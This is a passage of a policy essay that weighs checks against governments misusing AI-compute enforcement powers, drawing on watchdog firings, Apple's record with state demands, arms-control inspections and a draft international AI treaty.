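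In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. With one Republican left, the board could not open or close projects, The Record reports, though its staff could continue work already approved. Two of the three sued, and in May a judge ruled in their favour. The law doesn't expressly forbid such firings, but the judge found that at-will removal conflicted with the board's design as an expert, nonpartisan body (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling within months. It then paused the case to await a Supreme Court case on the president's power to dismiss officials, according to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025), in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.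 In November 2026 James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the judges to protect the board.

In January 2025, Trump also fired about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. A judge later found the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate the watchdogs who had sued, reasoning that the president could give proper notice and fire them again.

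Something similar happened in Greece. Parliament had already cut the telecommunications privacy authority's power to notify people of surveillance when the authority audited a phone company and confirmed that the intelligence service had tapped a serving minister and the head of the armed forces. In September 2023, shortly before the authority was due to vote on fining the service, a parliamentary committee replaced several of its members. Boards like these can be good at finding abuse, but they are vulnerable because the people they investigate, or those people's allies, usually control the appointments.

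### What Apple refused and what it removed

Governments can't change the software on most phones without the manufacturer, so a company that refuses can stop a scheme before anyone suffers. Apple is the best-documented case, and it has both defied governments and obeyed them:

| Year | Demand | Apple's response | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The FBI wanted new software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone | Refused and went to court | The FBI paid someone else to open the phone and dropped the case |
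| 2019 | Chinese state media attacked an app that mapped police in Hong Kong | Removed it | Apple accepted that people had used it to ambush officers |
| 2021 | Russia wanted to suppress a voting guide from Alexei Navalny's allies | Removed it on the first day of voting | Officials had threatened technology companies' local staff with prosecution |
| 2024 | China ordered the removal of WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram | Removed them | A legal order citing national security |
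| 2024 | Russia demanded the removal of VPN apps | Removed them | An order from the communications regulator |
| 2025 | Britain secretly ordered access to encrypted backups | Refused, but withdrew the strongest encryption from British users | Apple could comply only by weakening its security |
| 2025 | The US attorney general demanded the removal of ICEBlock, which mapped immigration agents | Removed it | A request citing officers' safety, with no court order |

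The refusals concerned things that Apple would have had to build. In 2016 its chief executive, Tim Cook, called the software the FBI wanted "something we simply do not have", and Apple argued that it would endanger every iPhone. Apple's plan to reject India's preloaded app in 2025 fits the same pattern. The removals needed no engineering. In most countries people can install iPhone apps only through Apple's store, so Apple can already block any app, and a government only has to persuade it to do so.

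Differences in court independence could explain why Apple yielded in China and Russia, but not why it removed ICEBlock in the United States without a fight, nine years after resisting the FBI there. Apple was seeking tariff relief in 2025, but nobody has shown that this affected the decision. ICEBlock's developer has sued, arguing that officials coerced Apple.

A law that put an enforcement function into every phone would make it harder for a manufacturer to refuse a demand to disable an editor's device. The manufacturer could no longer say that it lacked the means, only that it was unwilling, and in the cases above companies rarely held that position for long. A company's refusal is therefore most effective before the law passes.

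Pressure from a foreign government can help a company resist a state's demands. After Apple's dispute with Britain became public, American officials objected, and in August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped its demand. British media reported in October that ministers had issued a new order covering only British users, which addressed the American objection but did not protect people in Britain.

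### How a rival's inspectors could protect citizens

A government can dismiss its own watchdogs but not those of another country. If a treaty required the United States and China to examine each other's enforcement software before either could install it, each side's engineers would look for hidden functions, because an undeclared one might help the other side cheat. They would probably find a concealed file scanner or a secret way of sending commands, even if they didn't care about the people it would affect. Baker and colleagues propose "mutually vetted" monitoring devices for data centres, and the same vetting could cover personal computers. A government that expelled the inspectors would appear to be preparing to break the treaty.

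Rival states have admitted each other's inspectors before, though slowly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. After a 1987 treaty banned medium-range missiles, Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a rocket plant in Utah for 13 years, and American inspectors outside one at Votkinsk in Russia. They checked what left the factory gates and had no reason to enter anyone's home.

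A rival state's inspection of enforcement software works in the citizen's favour, but its inspection of the results may not, because the rival worries about too little enforcement rather than too much. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) imagined China saying that it had told its citizens to hand over their processors, and the United States wondering whether they had. He wanted foreign verification of this enforcement, though he expected it to be hard. His proposal left out gaming processors. If the same demand for verification were extended to home computers, it would push each government to search its own people more thoroughly.

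Inspectors could also be dangerous, since a foreign intelligence service could use the register of devices to find exiles. Inspectors should therefore see the code and the total number of stop orders, but never anyone's name.

### Why nuclear inspectors stay out of homes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checks governments' accounts of their nuclear material. Countries declare what they hold and where, and inspectors visit those sites to count it. This works because making a bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing them takes reactors or enrichment plants. Nobody can produce them at home, so searching homes would add almost nothing.

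Nuclear inspectors have gained wider access when countries' declarations proved incomplete. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large hidden programme in Iraq, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that gives them access to some undeclared places. In January 2003, under a Security Council resolution, UN inspectors searched the Baghdad home of an Iraqi physicist and found about 3,000 pages of documents on uranium enrichment. Inspectors usually stay out of private homes because the evidence tends to be elsewhere, not because of any firm principle.

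If an owner refuses a surprise inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, American law requires the government to get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause before inspecting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar surprise visits, called challenge inspections, for sites suspected of exceeding limits on AI computation. Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it, but no country had requested one by 2025.

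The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also provides for challenge inspections, but its council must approve them. Because the United States and China have to agree on every new step, it seems either could block an inspection of itself. The chemical treaty's rule on challenge inspections would be better.

AI inspectors could follow the nuclear model for as long as dangerous training needs a data centre, because a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. If the limit on cluster size fell to a single home machine, the evidence would be in people's houses. Barnett describes a last resort for data centres whose monitoring nobody trusts, which is to switch off the chips and let a rival state's inspectors confirm that they are off. This reveals nothing about anyone's data, but doing it in homes would mean confiscating people's computers.

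### Why two governments might drop protections together

1a3orn called Plan A's privacy rules detachable, and a simple example shows why. Suppose each government gains one point by removing its own citizens' protections, loses nothing when the other does the same, and loses ten when the other trains a forbidden model. Each government will then make sure the other obeys the training limit, but not the privacy rule. Both gain a point by dropping the privacy rule, and the citizens who lose their protections take no part in the negotiation. This incentive is the mechanism behind the twin-plan argument.

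A commenter on 1a3orn's *AI 2040* essay suggested an exception. Many European governments would want to use a shared European AI for state secrets, so they would audit one another to check for spying, and ordinary customers would benefit too. The commenter was discussing AI services, but if ministers' phones had to run the same enforcement software as everyone else's, governments would also have a selfish reason to keep that software free of spyware. However, they would be tempted to exempt themselves, as Iran's rulers did during the internet shutdowns.

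Governments also act when another country spies on their citizens. The European Union's top court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The United States responded in 2022 with new limits on surveillance and a way for Europeans to complain. The EU had leverage because American companies needed the data, but it used that leverage to protect Europeans, and American dissidents gained little.

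### MIRI's three safeguards

Scher and colleagues describe their three protections against abuse at home in a single sentence, so the draft's details are a better guide to how much each would achieve.

Multilateral control is the most valuable check, but the draft applies it to the wrong decisions for protecting dissent. Each council member can veto the technical body's changes to the rules, but each country punishes violators through its own agency. A foreign veto would protect a dissident only if it also covered software updates and the conditions for stopping a device. Aarne and Petrie add that countries could write protections into national law or even their constitutions, which would help most where judges are independent.

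How narrow an enforcement power is depends on who interprets it. Under the draft, officials must assume that anyone whose unauthorised AI development breaks the limits is trying to create superintelligence. That makes sense for a company with a thousand hidden chips, but it would turn a student's technical violation on a modified gaming computer into an accusation of endangering humanity. The presumption should apply only to data centres.

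**Transparency** is the weakest of the three. The draft asks for reports to the council that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. It also suggests adopting the intelligence agencies' rule that nobody may pass on shared information without the supplying agency's permission. Scher and colleagues note that this rule can keep information even from oversight bodies. An abusive ministry could use it to hide its stop orders from its own parliament.

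The draft's protection for whistleblowers is stronger. It forbids retaliation, cancels any contract that would silence them and covers their families. But it applies to people who report breaches of the treaty or risks of human extinction. An official who revealed that a newspaper's machines were on the list of disabled computers would probably not qualify. Extending the protection to people who report abuse of the enforcement system would be a small change, and it would cover those most likely to know of such abuse.

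### Which checks last longest

The ranking below starts with the checks that would best protect people from a government determined to misuse the system. The order is a judgement based on when each check acts, whether it needs the government's cooperation, and how fast the government could remove it.

| Check | When it acts | Does it need the government's consent? | How quickly it could go |
|---|---|---|---|
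| Manufacturer that refuses to build the function | Before harm | No, unless a law compels it | Months, through new legislation |
| Foreign state that must sign software changes | Before harm | Only when the treaty begins | As long as leaving the treaty takes, or at once if both governments agree |
| Sunset clause | Before the next term of the power | No, but a majority can renew it | One vote, or an executive order that evades it |
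| Court approval in advance | Before harm | Partly, because judges rely on honest applications | Usually years, by replacing judges |
| Lawsuits and criminal trials | After harm | Largely, because the government holds the evidence | Years, though delay can be enough |
| Oversight board | Mostly after harm | Yes, for access and appointments | A day |
| Manufacturer once the function exists | Rarely acts | Not formally | Days, through threats or a legal order |

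Boards and trials are the best at finding out what happened, but they need records that the government controls. The fullest spyware inquiry, in Poland, came only after the government had changed. Manufacturers, foreign signatories and sunset clauses can block a power without anyone proving abuse or knowing how officials would use the power. They can also block a legitimate power, which a government facing a real emergency would object to.

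Court approval ranks in the middle because its strength varies between countries. Indian officials ignored many of the Supreme Court's rules on internet shutdowns even though nobody had captured the court. In an autocracy, court approval would fall to the bottom, together with the sunset clause. A foreign signature would be almost the only check left, and it would last only until the other government had a reason to give it up.
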